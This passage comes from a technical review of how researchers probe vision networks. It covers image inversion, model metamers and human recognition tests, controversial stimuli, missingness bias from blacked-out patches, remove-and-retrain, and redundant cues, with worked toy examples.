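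Recent decoders produce much sharper pictures, but the sharpness comes partly from image generators. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) used activations from just before a classifier's final pooling step to guide a diffusion model that could already generate realistic images. ResNet-50 gave the original and the rebuilt image the same top label in 63% of cases, and SwinV2, a more recent, transformer-based network, did so in 81%. The activations matched less well, with typical cosine similarities of 0.40 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for SwinV2, where 1 means that they differ at most in overall strength. The rebuilt images are plausible guesses about the original, but they don't reliably show which images the network treats as the same.

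Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, built a decoder that estimates how uncertain each part of the image is given the activations, then fills the gaps with plausible detail. It can therefore produce several pictures from the same activations. They tested it on recent networks such as DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. They wanted to give people and other vision models a usable picture when only the activations are available, and invented detail is acceptable for that purpose.

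Decoders are more useful for comparing networks, because similar decoders should add similar knowledge of photographs to each network's reconstructions. Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared SigLIP with SigLIP2 in *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, describing the two as differing only in training objective. They found that networks trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information than those trained only on tasks such as matching pictures to text.

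### Images that maximise one unit

Unit visualisation, often called feature visualisation, uses a similar search to make one unit's activation as large as possible, rather than to match all of a layer's activations for a real picture. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the aim is to show what a network, or part of it, responds to. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) treats matching and maximising as versions of one problem with different losses.

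If the unit computes x1 + x2, its response has no maximum, so the search can keep raising both pixels. Researchers therefore have to limit the image, and the result shows an extreme response, not an ordinary one. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested how much people learn from such images. People saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate a unit more. They were right about 67% of the time after seeing either visualisations or real photographs that strongly activated the unit, and 60% of the time with no examples.

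Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found in *Don't trust your eyes* that ordinary networks process these visualisations very differently from natural images. This is less of a problem for inversion, because the rebuilt image's activations at the chosen layer must be close to those of a real photograph. But earlier layers may still respond to the rebuilt image unusually.

### Images recovered from altered activations

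Inversion normally starts with activations that a real image caused. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, first added random noise to them and then searched for the image whose activations came closest to the noisy version. They measured the change as 1 minus the correlation between the original and altered activations. If Var(h) is the variance of the original activations, a change of c requires noise with a variance of about

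Var(h) × (1/(1 − c)² − 1)

For c = 0.7, that is ten times the variance of the activations. Even so, the pixels of images recovered from the lower layers of VGG19 usually correlated above 0.9 with those of the original. Results were similar for the lower and middle layers of DINOv2 and the lower layers of CLIP.

Redundancy is the likely reason. The first layer of VGG19 turns an image's 150,528 numbers into about 3.2 million, so many activations carry overlapping information. If 100 activations record the same pixel, each with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise to a tenth. The search does something similar by finding an image that fits all the activations as well as possible.

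Onoo and colleagues define representation size as the largest change that still allows accurate recovery. It averaged 0.81 at the first of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers, 0.73 at the fifth, 0.40 at the ninth and 0.11 at the thirteenth. They used the generator from *Deep Image Prior*, which removes some noise on its own. When they added noise directly to the pixels and used only the generator, the size was 0.32. The generator alone therefore can't explain the results for the early layers, but the value at the ninth layer varied so much between images that it is not clearly higher than 0.32.

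Images of pure noise had a representation size of zero at every layer. Onoo and colleagues connect this to what the network has learned, but the generator may explain this result too. A generator that suppresses irregular fine detail will reproduce noise poorly whatever the network encodes, as happened with the regulariser for natural-looking images in the tests by Nanda and colleagues.

These experiments show that early and middle layers can encode an image so redundantly that it can be recovered after heavy damage to the activations. They don't show that the network's answer depends on all that information, since the search that recovers the image is not part of the network. They are also consistent with the unrecognisable images from standard networks. Onoo and colleagues found that many sets of activations lead back to the same image. An invariance is the reverse, because many images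 produce the same activations. For example, a layer that recorded x1 + x2 a hundred times would preserve the sum through heavy noise but contain no information about the difference between x1 and x2.

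## Can people recognise images that a network treats as the same?

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look identical. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. They exist because the eye has only three types of colour-sensitive cell, called cones. Each type adds up the light it receives, weighted by its sensitivity to each wavelength λ:

cone response = Σ_λ light(λ) × sensitivity(λ)

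If two lights cause the same responses in the eye's three types of colour sensor, later stages of vision cannot tell them apart. This is why a screen can show yellow by mixing red and green light. Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, describe metamers, which are different stimuli that cause the same responses, as a classic tool for working out what a system responds to, since experiments with matching lights revealed that colour vision depends on three types of sensor.

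Feather and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks, which must also have metamers. For example, ResNet-50 takes in an image of 150,528 numbers, but its second-to-last stage has only 2,048 activations, so at least 148,480 independent kinds of tiny change to the image leave those activations almost unchanged. People must also ignore many differences between images, so the test is whether they ignore the same ones as the network.

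### Why the test asks for recognition

If a network ignores only what people ignore when they recognise objects, people should see a cat in every metamer of a cat photograph, meaning every image that activates the network in the same way as the photograph. Recognisable metamers are therefore necessary for a match with human recognition, but not sufficient. The test detects only changes that people notice and the network doesn't respond to, so a network can pass it and still respond to changes that people don't notice, such as adversarial perturbations.

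In the test for coloured lights, the two lights have to be indistinguishable. Feather and colleagues considered that too strict for networks, because a network trained only to name objects doesn't need to keep every detail that lets a person tell two photographs apart, such as the angle of a cat's whisker. Instead, they asked people to name the object in the metamer. Someone who can't name it could also tell the metamer from the original photograph, so a network that fails this test would fail the stricter one too.

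### Making the images and showing them to people

The experiments used 400 photographs, 25 from each of the 16 standard categories. The search for each stage of a network started from random noise and ran for 24,000 steps without a regulariser. The maximum step size was halved every 3,000 steps so that the image could settle.

Each finished image had to pass two checks. First, its activations had to match the photograph's much better than those of randomly paired images would. Feather and colleagues measured the match in three ways and compared it with a million random pairs. One of the measures was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

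SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σx² / Σ(x − y)²)

Here x is the photograph's activations and y is the metamer's. If the mismatch is a tenth as large as the activations, the ratio in brackets is 100 and the SNR is 20. Second, the network had to put the photograph and the metamer in the same one of the 16 categories.

Participants did a version of the standard experiment online, which showed each picture for 300 milliseconds. Each person saw a picture in only one form, either the photograph or a metamer from one stage, so nobody could name a metamer by remembering its original. The 12 image experiments included 270 people, slightly over 20 per experiment.

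Feather and colleagues first tested ten standard networks, five trained on ImageNet and five on larger collections. Metamers from the early stages closely resembled the photographs, and people could name them. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was close to chance (6.25%) at the last stages, where many of the images looked like noise. People's answers to these images showed no reliable pattern. Three of the networks ranked first, second and fourth at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, so predicting brain activity well did not guarantee human-like invariances. Two networks that recognise spoken words gave similar results with sounds.

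### Which kinds of training help

One possible cause is training on labels, which rewards a network for discarding everything except the category. Feather and colleagues tested four self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, using SimCLR or similar methods. Some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the end of the network. Such training explicitly teaches a network to ignore changes that the researchers chose, but nothing stops it from ignoring others as well.

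Self-supervised training may still help when combined with adversarial alterations. Nanda and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, using both ordinary and adversarial alterations. During the early and middle parts of training, its rebuilt images resembled the originals more than those from the best network trained adversarially with labels. Leaving out the colour alterations made little difference, although earlier work had found them important for accuracy.

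A preference for texture doesn't explain the unrecognisable metamers either. Feather and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and an AlexNet trained on stylised images to weaken that preference. People recognised these networks' metamers no better than those of the ordinary versions.

Adversarial training helped much more. People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained networks better than those of their standard counterparts. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not help, so the direction of the perturbations mattered. But late-stage metamers were still harder to recognise than photographs. The 16-way choice also makes the networks seem more human-like than they are, because people can beat chance on severely distorted pictures.

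Feather and colleagues also added a smoothness regulariser to the search for metamers of a standard AlexNet. This made the metamers easier to recognise, but not as much as adversarial training did, and the activations tended to match less well. At the strongest setting, only two of the 400 images for the first stage passed the checks.

The reason adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable is less clear. Across 26 networks, those that were more resistant to adversarial perturbations had more recognisable metamers (a correlation of 0.73), but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant, so something about the training other than the resistance it produces seems to matter.

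Of the two modified AlexNets with equal resistance but different metamers, one starts with fixed filters modelled on the first visual area of the brain and was trained with noise added to the filters' responses. The other blurs its activations slightly before each reduction in resolution. Without this blur, fine stripes can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. People recognised the second network's metamers from intermediate stages much better, but those from the last stages only a little better, so aliasing can explain only part of the problem.

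### Invariances peculiar to one network

Feather and colleagues showed each network's metamers to all the other networks to test whether late-stage metamers are unrecognisable to people because all networks ignore the same things that people notice. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better on those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 stages of different networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers.

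Many of these invariances therefore seem to be specific to one network. Adversarial training appears to remove some of them rather than replace them with new ones, because other networks recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better.

People might have peculiar invariances of their own. Nobody can yet run the search on a human brain, but if researchers could synthesise metamers for one person's visual system, perhaps nobody else would recognise them. The failure would then be common to systems that recognise things, rather than a difference between networks and people. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiar invariances in networks, so a recognition system doesn't have to have them. That shows networks can avoid them, but people might still have them.

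If the peculiarities differ between networks, an image that matches several networks at once should be easier to recognise. For example, suppose network i's response is s + p_i, where s is the strength of a cat's outline and p_i is the strength of a pattern that only this network detects. The photograph has s = 1 and no such patterns, so every network's response is 1. The search starts with everything at zero. With one network, it ends at s = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.5, because both affect the response equally. With four networks, strengthening the outline helps to match all four, while strengthening a pattern helps to match only one, so the search ends at s = 0.8 and each p_i = 0.2. A fifth network that detects none of these patterns would respond with 0.8 to this image, compared with 0.5 to the image made with one network.

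Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested this with sets of three or four networks. Their search rotated through the networks in a set, taking ten steps to match each one. They then measured how often about 25 networks not used in the search labelled the metamers correctly. For metamers from late layers, these networks were right 42% of the time on average, compared with under 20% in most of their earlier experiments. Sets of CNNs worked well, with or without adversarial training. Metamers from sets of standard transformers were hard to recognise. Those from adversarially trained transformers looked natural, but other networks often mislabelled them.

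The "late" layers in this study were 80% of the way through each network, so they don't exactly match the final stages where Feather and colleagues found the worst results. Metamers from early layers scored only 48%, although early layers keep most of the image. The search may therefore have left noise in the images that had little to do with the networks' invariances. Lukas and colleagues describe the CNN metamers as more human-like, but they didn't test people.

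Networks of similar design also share some invariances. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) sorted 80 networks into 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and ViT. They fitted each network to brain scans of eight people to predict activity in an early or intermediate visual area. For each photograph, they then searched for one image per family that preserved the predictions of every network in that family.

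They scored the change in predicted activity so that 0 means no change and 1 is the average difference between two unrelated photographs. The average score was 0.09 for networks in the family that had produced the image and 0.41 for networks in other families. So images that one family treats as equivalent often differ noticeably for another, though usually less than two unrelated photographs do.

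Images made with the VGG family preserved other families' predictions fairly well, but other families' images preserved VGG's predictions poorly. The reverse was true for MobileNet, a family of small networks. Part of this asymmetry may come from the method, since the families contained between 1 and 15 networks, and matching 15 is harder than matching one. Ono and colleagues didn't show the images to people or measure brain responses to them.

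### Is the search partly to blame?

When a noise-like image closely matches a cat photograph's activations, the network has a real invariance. But the search finds only a few of the vast number of matching images, and those few may not be typical.

Feather and colleagues tried other starting noise and search settings, but late-stage metamers remained hard to recognise. They acknowledge that the search doesn't sample all possible metamers evenly, which could exaggerate or hide differences between networks. For some networks, the search may find peculiar images more easily than recognisable ones. In the example with s and p_i, a network that was more sensitive to its own pattern would get a less recognisable metamer than a less sensitive network would, even if the same range of images were metamers for both.

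Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, searched for different images. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, tries to preserve the activation of a single unit, such as the output for "cup", and to move the image as far as possible from a reference picture. Let u(x) be the unit's activation for image x, let h(x) be the pixels or the activations at a chosen earlier layer, and let r be the reference picture. The two goals are

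stretch: make ‖h(x) − h(r)‖ as large as possible

squeeze: make |u(x) − u(r)| as small as possible

The method uses a generator, a network trained to produce natural-looking images, to turn 4,096 numbers into a picture. In each round, it tries 50 sets of numbers and ranks the resulting pictures on two goals, a larger distance and a lower activation error. One picture beats another if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. A picture at distance 200 with an error of 1 beats one at distance 180 with an error of 2, but neither beats nor loses to one at distance 250 with an error of 3. The top 30% shape the next round, and the search runs for up to 500 rounds. Because the method needs only the measured responses, not gradients, it could also work with living neurons.

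The changes in the image depended on which layer was stretched. Stretching the pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast. Stretching a middle layer changed texture and colour, and stretching a late layer changed the viewpoint or produced several objects. For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, stretching the pixels gave images that differed from their references by 271 on average, about twice the typical difference between two natural photographs.

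Tausani and colleagues showed 25 people images from 12 categories for 50 milliseconds each. People recognised the images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 better than those from a standard one. For the adversarially trained network, recognition was best after stretching the pixels and worst after stretching the late layer. The standard network showed the opposite trend, with the most recognisable images coming from stretching the late layer.

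The researchers also compared their images with metamers of the same photographs, using other networks instead of people as judges. The table shows how often adversarially trained networks chose the right category. Their answers followed the human results for the Stretch-and-Squeeze images more consistently than standard networks' answers did.

| ResNet-50 and layer | Metamers | Stretch-and-Squeeze |
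|---|---|---|
| Standard, pixels | 98.9% | 22.4% |
| Standard, middle | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Standard, late | 12.1% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained, pixels | 98.9% | 93.6% |
| Adversarially trained, middle | 98.5% | 85.7% |
| Adversarially trained, late | 99.0% | 88.8% |

The Stretch-and-Squeeze images were farther from the originals in every row, but they were more recognisable only for the late layer of the standard network, where the gap was large. This shows that people can recognise an image that differs greatly from the original at a late layer but still strongly activates the right output.

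The finding that metamers are unrecognisable can still be right, because a metamer has to match every activation at a layer, while a Stretch-and-Squeeze image has to preserve only one output, and only roughly. The generator also steers the search towards natural-looking pictures, much as a regulariser does. Tausani and colleagues note that it removed the fine, high-frequency patterns typical of images made to excite units in standard networks. This could explain much of the difference for the late layer.

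The standard network's low score in this comparison may also partly reflect an unsuccessful search for matching images. Tausani and colleagues measured the distance between each metamer's activations and those of the original photograph. At the late layer of the standard network, the average distance was 357, only slightly less than the 385 between two different photographs of the same category. For the adversarially trained network, the figures were 8 and 239. This is less of a concern for the human experiments by Feather and colleagues, who excluded images that failed their checks and reported correlations close to 1 between the activations.

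The unrecognisable images that passed those checks show that standard networks have invariances people don't share. We don't yet know what fraction of the matching images is unrecognisable.

### Metamers adapted to people's responses

Researchers can also start from human perception and look for changes that people don't notice. Kamao and colleagues do this by altering a photograph slightly and using each person's answers to decide how strongly to alter it next.

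The researchers still used a network to choose the kinds of change, since nobody could try every possible one. They calculated Gram matrices, the summaries of texture also used in style transfer, at an early, a middle and a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. From the matrices for 1,000 photographs, they extracted components that vary independently and kept three for each layer. To alter a photograph, the program picked one component, with value y, and searched for an image in which that value was y + t or y − t and the layer's other components were unchanged. Three layers, three components per layer and two directions gave 18 kinds of change.

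In each trial, a person sees the photograph and the altered version in random order, each for 200 milliseconds. They then see a third picture, identical to one of the first two, and say which one it matches. Someone who can't see the change is right half the time. The program adjusts t after each answer until it finds the point where the change becomes noticeable.

People were less sensitive to changes based on the early layer than to those based on the late one. Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network matches people less well in early processing than in late processing. This conclusion seems to contradict the finding that metamers become harder for people to recognise towards the end of a network.

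But the two experiments test opposite kinds of mismatch. Feather and colleagues looked for differences that people notice but that don't affect the network's responses, while Kamao and colleagues looked for differences that affect the responses but that people don't notice. An early layer that keeps nearly all the information in an image would do well in the first test and badly in the second. The second experiment also measured whether people could see any difference, rather than whether they could name the object, and it used only summaries of texture. Finally, comparing layers requires a common scale for t. Kamao and colleagues scaled each component by how much it varies between photographs, but a change of one unit may not mean the same thing at an early layer as at a late one.

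### Letting people choose between two networks

Feather and colleagues suggested a deeper reason for the late-stage failures. When the brain recognises an object, it may keep information about pose and lighting separate from the object's identity, rather than discarding it, so that later processes can use either. A network that models how images arise, instead of only mapping them to labels, might also keep more of what people notice. They expected such generative models to have more recognisable metamers, but said that methods for building them at the scale of human recognition were still lacking.

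Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, had earlier compared generative models with ordinary classifiers by synthesising images on which two models disagreed and asking people what they saw. Ordinary test images are inefficient for this purpose. If two models each agree with people on 98% of photographs, they can disagree with each other on at most 4%, so at least 96% of the photographs don't help show which model matches people better.

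According to a talk abstract with the same main title, *Controversial stimuli*, an image is controversial if one model confidently assigns it to one category and the other confidently assigns it to another. A search for such an image can start from noise and repeatedly raise the lower of the two confidences. If model A gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and model B gives "7" a probability of 0.4, the search changes the image to raise the 0.4 without letting the 0.9 fall below it. It stops when both are high. The image can't be clearly a 3 and clearly a 7, so at least one model must be wrong about how people will see it.

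People judge what a controversial image shows, and they can reject both networks' answers. In a test with adversarial perturbations, the experimenter instead assumes that the original label is still correct. Controversial images also allow a direct comparison of two networks by showing which one better predicts what people see, whereas a metamer shows that a network ignores something.

Golan and colleagues used handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The models included ordinary classifiers, adversarially trained ones and generative models. People viewed hundreds of controversial images, as well as natural ones, and judged how likely each digit or type of object was to be present. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted these judgements.

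For digits, the model that best explained people's answers was fully generative. It recognises a digit by testing how well it can produce the image as a 0, as a 1 and so on. It can therefore reject noise that activates a classifier's "3" output, because the noise doesn't look like any 3 the model can produce. For the small photographs, the best model was a hybrid that learns both to label images and to estimate how probable they are. No model fully explained people's answers.

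Text-to-image generators make human-like choices and errors, which partly supports this for larger images, although some of their advantage may come from ignoring fine detail. The ranking by Golan and colleagues applies only to the models they compared. A new model might share the top-ranked model's mistakes, and revealing them would require new images on which those two models disagree with a third model.

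Researchers have since extended the method from people's answers to brain activity. Standard and adversarially trained sound networks predict nearly the same brain responses to natural sounds, even though their metamers differ. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes a way to synthesise sounds on which two models' predictions differ across an entire sensory area. One such sound can test the models on all the recorded responses at once, whereas designing a separate sound for each of hundreds or thousands of responses would be impractical.

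## Does a changed answer show what the network had learned?

Suppose an experimenter spoils the outlines in a set of cat photographs, and a network then recognises fewer of the cats. It is tempting to conclude that training had taught the network to recognise cats by their outlines. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The alteration removed the outline and nothing else.
2. Accuracy fell because the outline was missing.
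3. The network therefore relied on the outline.
4. Training had therefore taught it to do so.

Step 1 is rarely completely true, because shuffled images keep pieces of contour and smoothed images lose some. But even if an alteration made it completely true, the other three steps would still have problems.

### Altered images are unfamiliar

An altered image differs from the images the network trained on, and that difference can change the network's answer regardless of what the alteration removed. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this distortion missingness bias and studies it with black patches, which researchers often use to cover part of a photograph and see whether that part mattered. When Jain, Salman and colleagues blacked out patches of a flatworm photograph, a ResNet-50 labelled it a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling,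 depending on which patches they covered. A photograph with scattered black squares looks a little like a crossword, so the network was probably responding to the squares.

The same thing happened across ImageNet. With half of each photograph blacked out, ResNet-50 predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, far too often. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its new answers had little to do with the original picture.

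One measure of the bias compares how often the network chooses each class before and after the covering. If p_c is the share of the original images that it assigns to class c, and q_c is the share of the covered images, then

missingness bias = Σ_c q_c ln(q_c / p_c)

The bias is 0 if the shares stay the same. If a network divides brain scans equally between "tumour" and "healthy", but calls 90% of the covered scans healthy, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5), or about 0.37. The measure misses errors that balance out, so the same network would score 0 if it swapped the two labels on every covered scan.

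A ViT offers a way around the problem, because researchers can leave patches out instead of painting them black. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small ViT classified the flatworm as either a flatworm or a sea slug, and its answers across ImageNet stayed evenly spread over the classes. The benefit depends on leaving the patches out. When Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) painted patches of brain scans black in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, a ViT changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" even when the tumour was still clearly visible.

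Sridhar and colleagues found that a simple correction reduces the bias. They replace z, the list of class scores for a covered image, with Wz + b. Without changing the network, they choose W and b so that the corrected answers match its answers to the uncovered images as often as possible. On several medical tasks this worked at least as well as retraining the network. If adjusting the final scores in the same way for every image restores the answer "tumour", the scores still contained information about the tumour, so the original change of answer was not evidence that the network needed the covered parts. The method suits tasks with few classes, because for ImageNet's 1,000 classes W and b together contain about a million numbers and could easily overfit.

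Shuffling and blurring also produce unfamiliar images. Burgert and colleagues copied the borders of shuffled squares onto intact photographs, which controlled for one unfamiliar element but not for the other oddities of a shuffled image.

### Retraining on the altered images

Another solution is to make the altered images familiar by training networks on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. This reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new ResNet-50s trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them.

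The researchers used this idea to build remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a test of methods that rate how much each pixel contributed to a network's answer. The experimenter removes the highest-rated pixels from both the training and the test images, trains five new networks from random starting weights, and measures their accuracy. If the ratings are good, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing random pixels.

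Retraining deals with unfamiliarity but, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, it replaces the original network with a different one. Suppose the original network recognises cats only by their fur. A new network trained on images without the fur can learn to use the outline instead, and may be just as accurate. The result would suggest that fur didn't matter, although the original network depended on it entirely.

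A small artificial example from the same study illustrates the difference. Hooker and colleagues gave a linear model 16 inputs, only four of which contained any signal about the label. When they removed the other 12 first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models lost no accuracy until the four informative inputs began to disappear. The researchers use this result to argue for retraining, because the 12 inputs were uninformative.

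However, all 16 inputs also contained noise from a shared source. A model can use an input that contains only noise to remove the noise from another. If u = signal + noise and v = noise, then u − v = signal, so a model that computes u − v goes wrong when v is missing, even though v alone contains no information about the label. The best linear model for these data uses the 12 inputs in this way. The original model therefore depended on them, and the retrained models learned to work without them. Retraining correctly identified which inputs carried information but misidentified which ones the original model used.

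Accuracy after retraining also depends on how the removed pixels are arranged. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle of the same total area from photographs of 200 kinds of bird. They chose both at random, without consulting any network:

| Share of the image removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
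|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. A method can therefore get a better ROAR score just because the removed pixels are clustered together. Song and colleagues blurred the pixel ratings from several methods, which made the removed regions more compact. Blurring cannot add any information about the network the ratings came from, but it lowered the accuracy of the retrained networks in 76 of 81 comparisons, which counts as an improvement under ROAR.

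Jain and colleagues avoided training a new network for every cue by removing a random half of the patches from each image during training. A ResNet-50 trained this way changed its answers much less often when they later covered parts of the test images. An experimenter could use one such network to compare many removals, since the altered images would all resemble its training images. The conclusions would still be about that network, which may rely on different features from one trained on whole photographs.

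### When one cue can replace another

Even if the altered images were completely familiar to a network, removing one cue at a time could be misleading about what it had learned. For example, suppose three toy networks classify cats, and in the original photographs the outline and the fur each identify the animal perfectly. One network can identify a cat from either cue alone, one needs both, and one uses only the outline.

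| Cues removed | Network that needs either cue | Network that needs both cues | Network that uses only the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Right | Right | Right |
| Outline | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Fur | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Both | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

An experimenter who removed only the outline could not distinguish the network that needs both cues from the one that ignores fur. Removing each cue separately would make the network that can answer from either cue alone seem to rely on neither. Removing both cues at once has the same effect on all three networks. No single removal tells all three apart, but comparing the results of removing the outline with those of removing the fur does. The experimenter still has to remove both cues at once to check that the network that can answer from either one isn't using something else, such as the background.

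A single number can summarise how the cues work together. Score 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

interaction = score with both − score with outline only − score with fur only

For the network that needs either cue, this is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so the cues are redundant. For the network that needs both, it is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the cues work only in combination. For the network that uses only the outline, it is 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.

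Even with the full table, we can't distinguish every possible network. One that used fur only when it found no outline would give the same four answers as the network that needs either cue, but it would never use fur on ordinary photographs. An image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin would help to tell them apart, because the network that uses fur only as a backup would always answer "cat".

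Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea of causation behind most such experiments, in which C is a cause of E if E would not have happened without C. When two causes are each enough to produce the effect, neither meets this condition, so an experiment that removes one at a time will miss both. Philosophers call this overdetermination. It should be common in photographs, where outline, fur, colour and background often indicate the same animal.

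Removing parts of a network raises the same difficulty as removing parts of an image. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a network of 19 neurons that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves. The researchers disabled its neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in many combinations.

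The results of removing single parts made little sense. Cutting one neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, but removing the whole neuron, including that connection, did almost no harm.

Fakhar and Hilgetag knew the network's complete wiring, so they could work out why. The neuron stands for the choice to do nothing. Another neuron excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Cutting only the self-connection makes the neuron overactive, and the player freezes. If the input that excites it is also cut, the player works again, so the self-connection mattered only because it counteracted that input.

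To allow for such effects, Fakhar and Hilgetag averaged each part's contribution over many combinations of damage, using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. This ranked the neuron that had seemed unimportant as the most influential. But an average can hide how the parts work together. In the toy example, outline and fur would each get 0.5 whether the network needs both cues or either one is enough. The interaction score distinguishes these two networks. Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated a similar score for pairs of connections, and it was highest for the self-connection and the input it counteracted.

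Testing every combination of cues quickly becomes impractical, because n cues can be present or absent in 2ⁿ ways. Three cues, such as shape, texture and colour, need eight conditions, but ten need 1,024. Removing several cues also makes an image less familiar to the network than removing one, so removing cues together to account for redundancy makes missingness bias worse.

A similar trade-off arises inside the network. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found that common ways of changing activations often produce patterns that would not normally occur. Some of these are harmless because later layers don't respond to the difference. Others trigger normally inactive pathways, producing behaviour the network would not otherwise show.

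### Encoded but not used

A network may have learned about a feature even if altering that feature doesn't change its answer, because its activations may contain information that doesn't affect the answer. For example, a decoder recovered much more shape information from AlexNet's activations than the network's answers reflected.

Hermann and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 holds shape information that its answers mostly don't reflect. Just before the last pooling step, a decoder identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%. The network's own answers matched the shape in only 16.3% of them. Shape became harder to decode after pooling, which averages activations over all positions, so some of the information was lost near the output.

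Naming a shape doesn't require much detail, however. In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) tested whether a decoder could recover an object's whole silhouette from the activations. They scored each predicted silhouette by dividing the area it shared with the true one by the total area the two covered. They did the same for the background and averaged the two scores. They used a network with random weights as a lower limit and a network trained together with the decoder to find silhouettes as an upper limit.

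| ResNet-50 | Overlap with a one-layer decoder | Overlap with a three-layer decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.0% | 58.0% |
| Trained on ImageNet, then frozen | 70.6% | 79.8% |
| Trained together with the decoder | 80.2% | 82.2% |

With the three-layer decoder, the ImageNet network came within three points of the upper limit, although its training had never required it to trace an outline. With the simpler decoder, it fell almost ten points short. How much a network seems to encode therefore depends partly on how much processing the decoder does.

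A network can rely more on shape without encoding outlines more precisely. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet strongly prefers shape in cue-conflict images, but the silhouettes decoded from its features were slightly less accurate than the standard network's for ordinary photographs (76.4%, compared with 79.8%). They were more accurate for stylised images (60.3%, compared with 45.7%). When a second decoder had to label each pixel of the stylised images with the right class, the overlap was 26.4%, so a network can evidently encode an object's location better than its class.

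In another experiment, Islam and colleagues identified the units most related to shape or texture and trained decoders on one group at a time. Decoders for the standard network did better with the texture units, and decoders for the shape-preferring network did better with the shape units. The researchers conclude that the shape-preferring network relies more on its shape units. But the experiment only measured how useful each group of units was to a decoder. To test whether the network itself relies on those units, the researchers would have had to remove them from the network and measure its classifications.

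### Recognising drawings with features learned from photographs

Retraining only the later part of a network is another way to test whether earlier layers contain useful information. Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020), in *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, showed VGG-16 the same 42 objects as photographs, line drawings and highly simplified sketches. The network recognised the photographs well but did poorly on the drawings and sketches. People were almost perfect on photographs and drawings and only slightly worse on sketches.

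Inside the network, the drawings and photographs were more alike than its answers suggested. The researchers measured how much each object's activations differed from those of every other object, then compared the pattern for photographs with the pattern for drawings. In the middle layers, two objects that had similar activations as photographs tended to have similar activations as drawings too. This agreement dropped sharply in the later layers.

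Singer and colleagues then froze the early and middle layers and retrained the rest on about 50 drawings for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Afterwards the network recognised the line drawings about as well as photographs. So the features that the frozen layers had learned from photographs were enough to recognise drawings, but the original later layers had not used them that way. An experimenter who saw only the original answers might have concluded that the network had learned nothing that applied to drawings.

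The retraining did not help with the simplified sketches. The frozen layers may lack the necessary information, or the training drawings may have been too detailed to teach the later layers how to use it. The experiment also did not test random weights in the frozen layers, so it can't show how much of the success came from training on photographs. A network can learn a lot by training new later layers, even if the earlier ones are untrained.

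### Visual details that don't reach the answer

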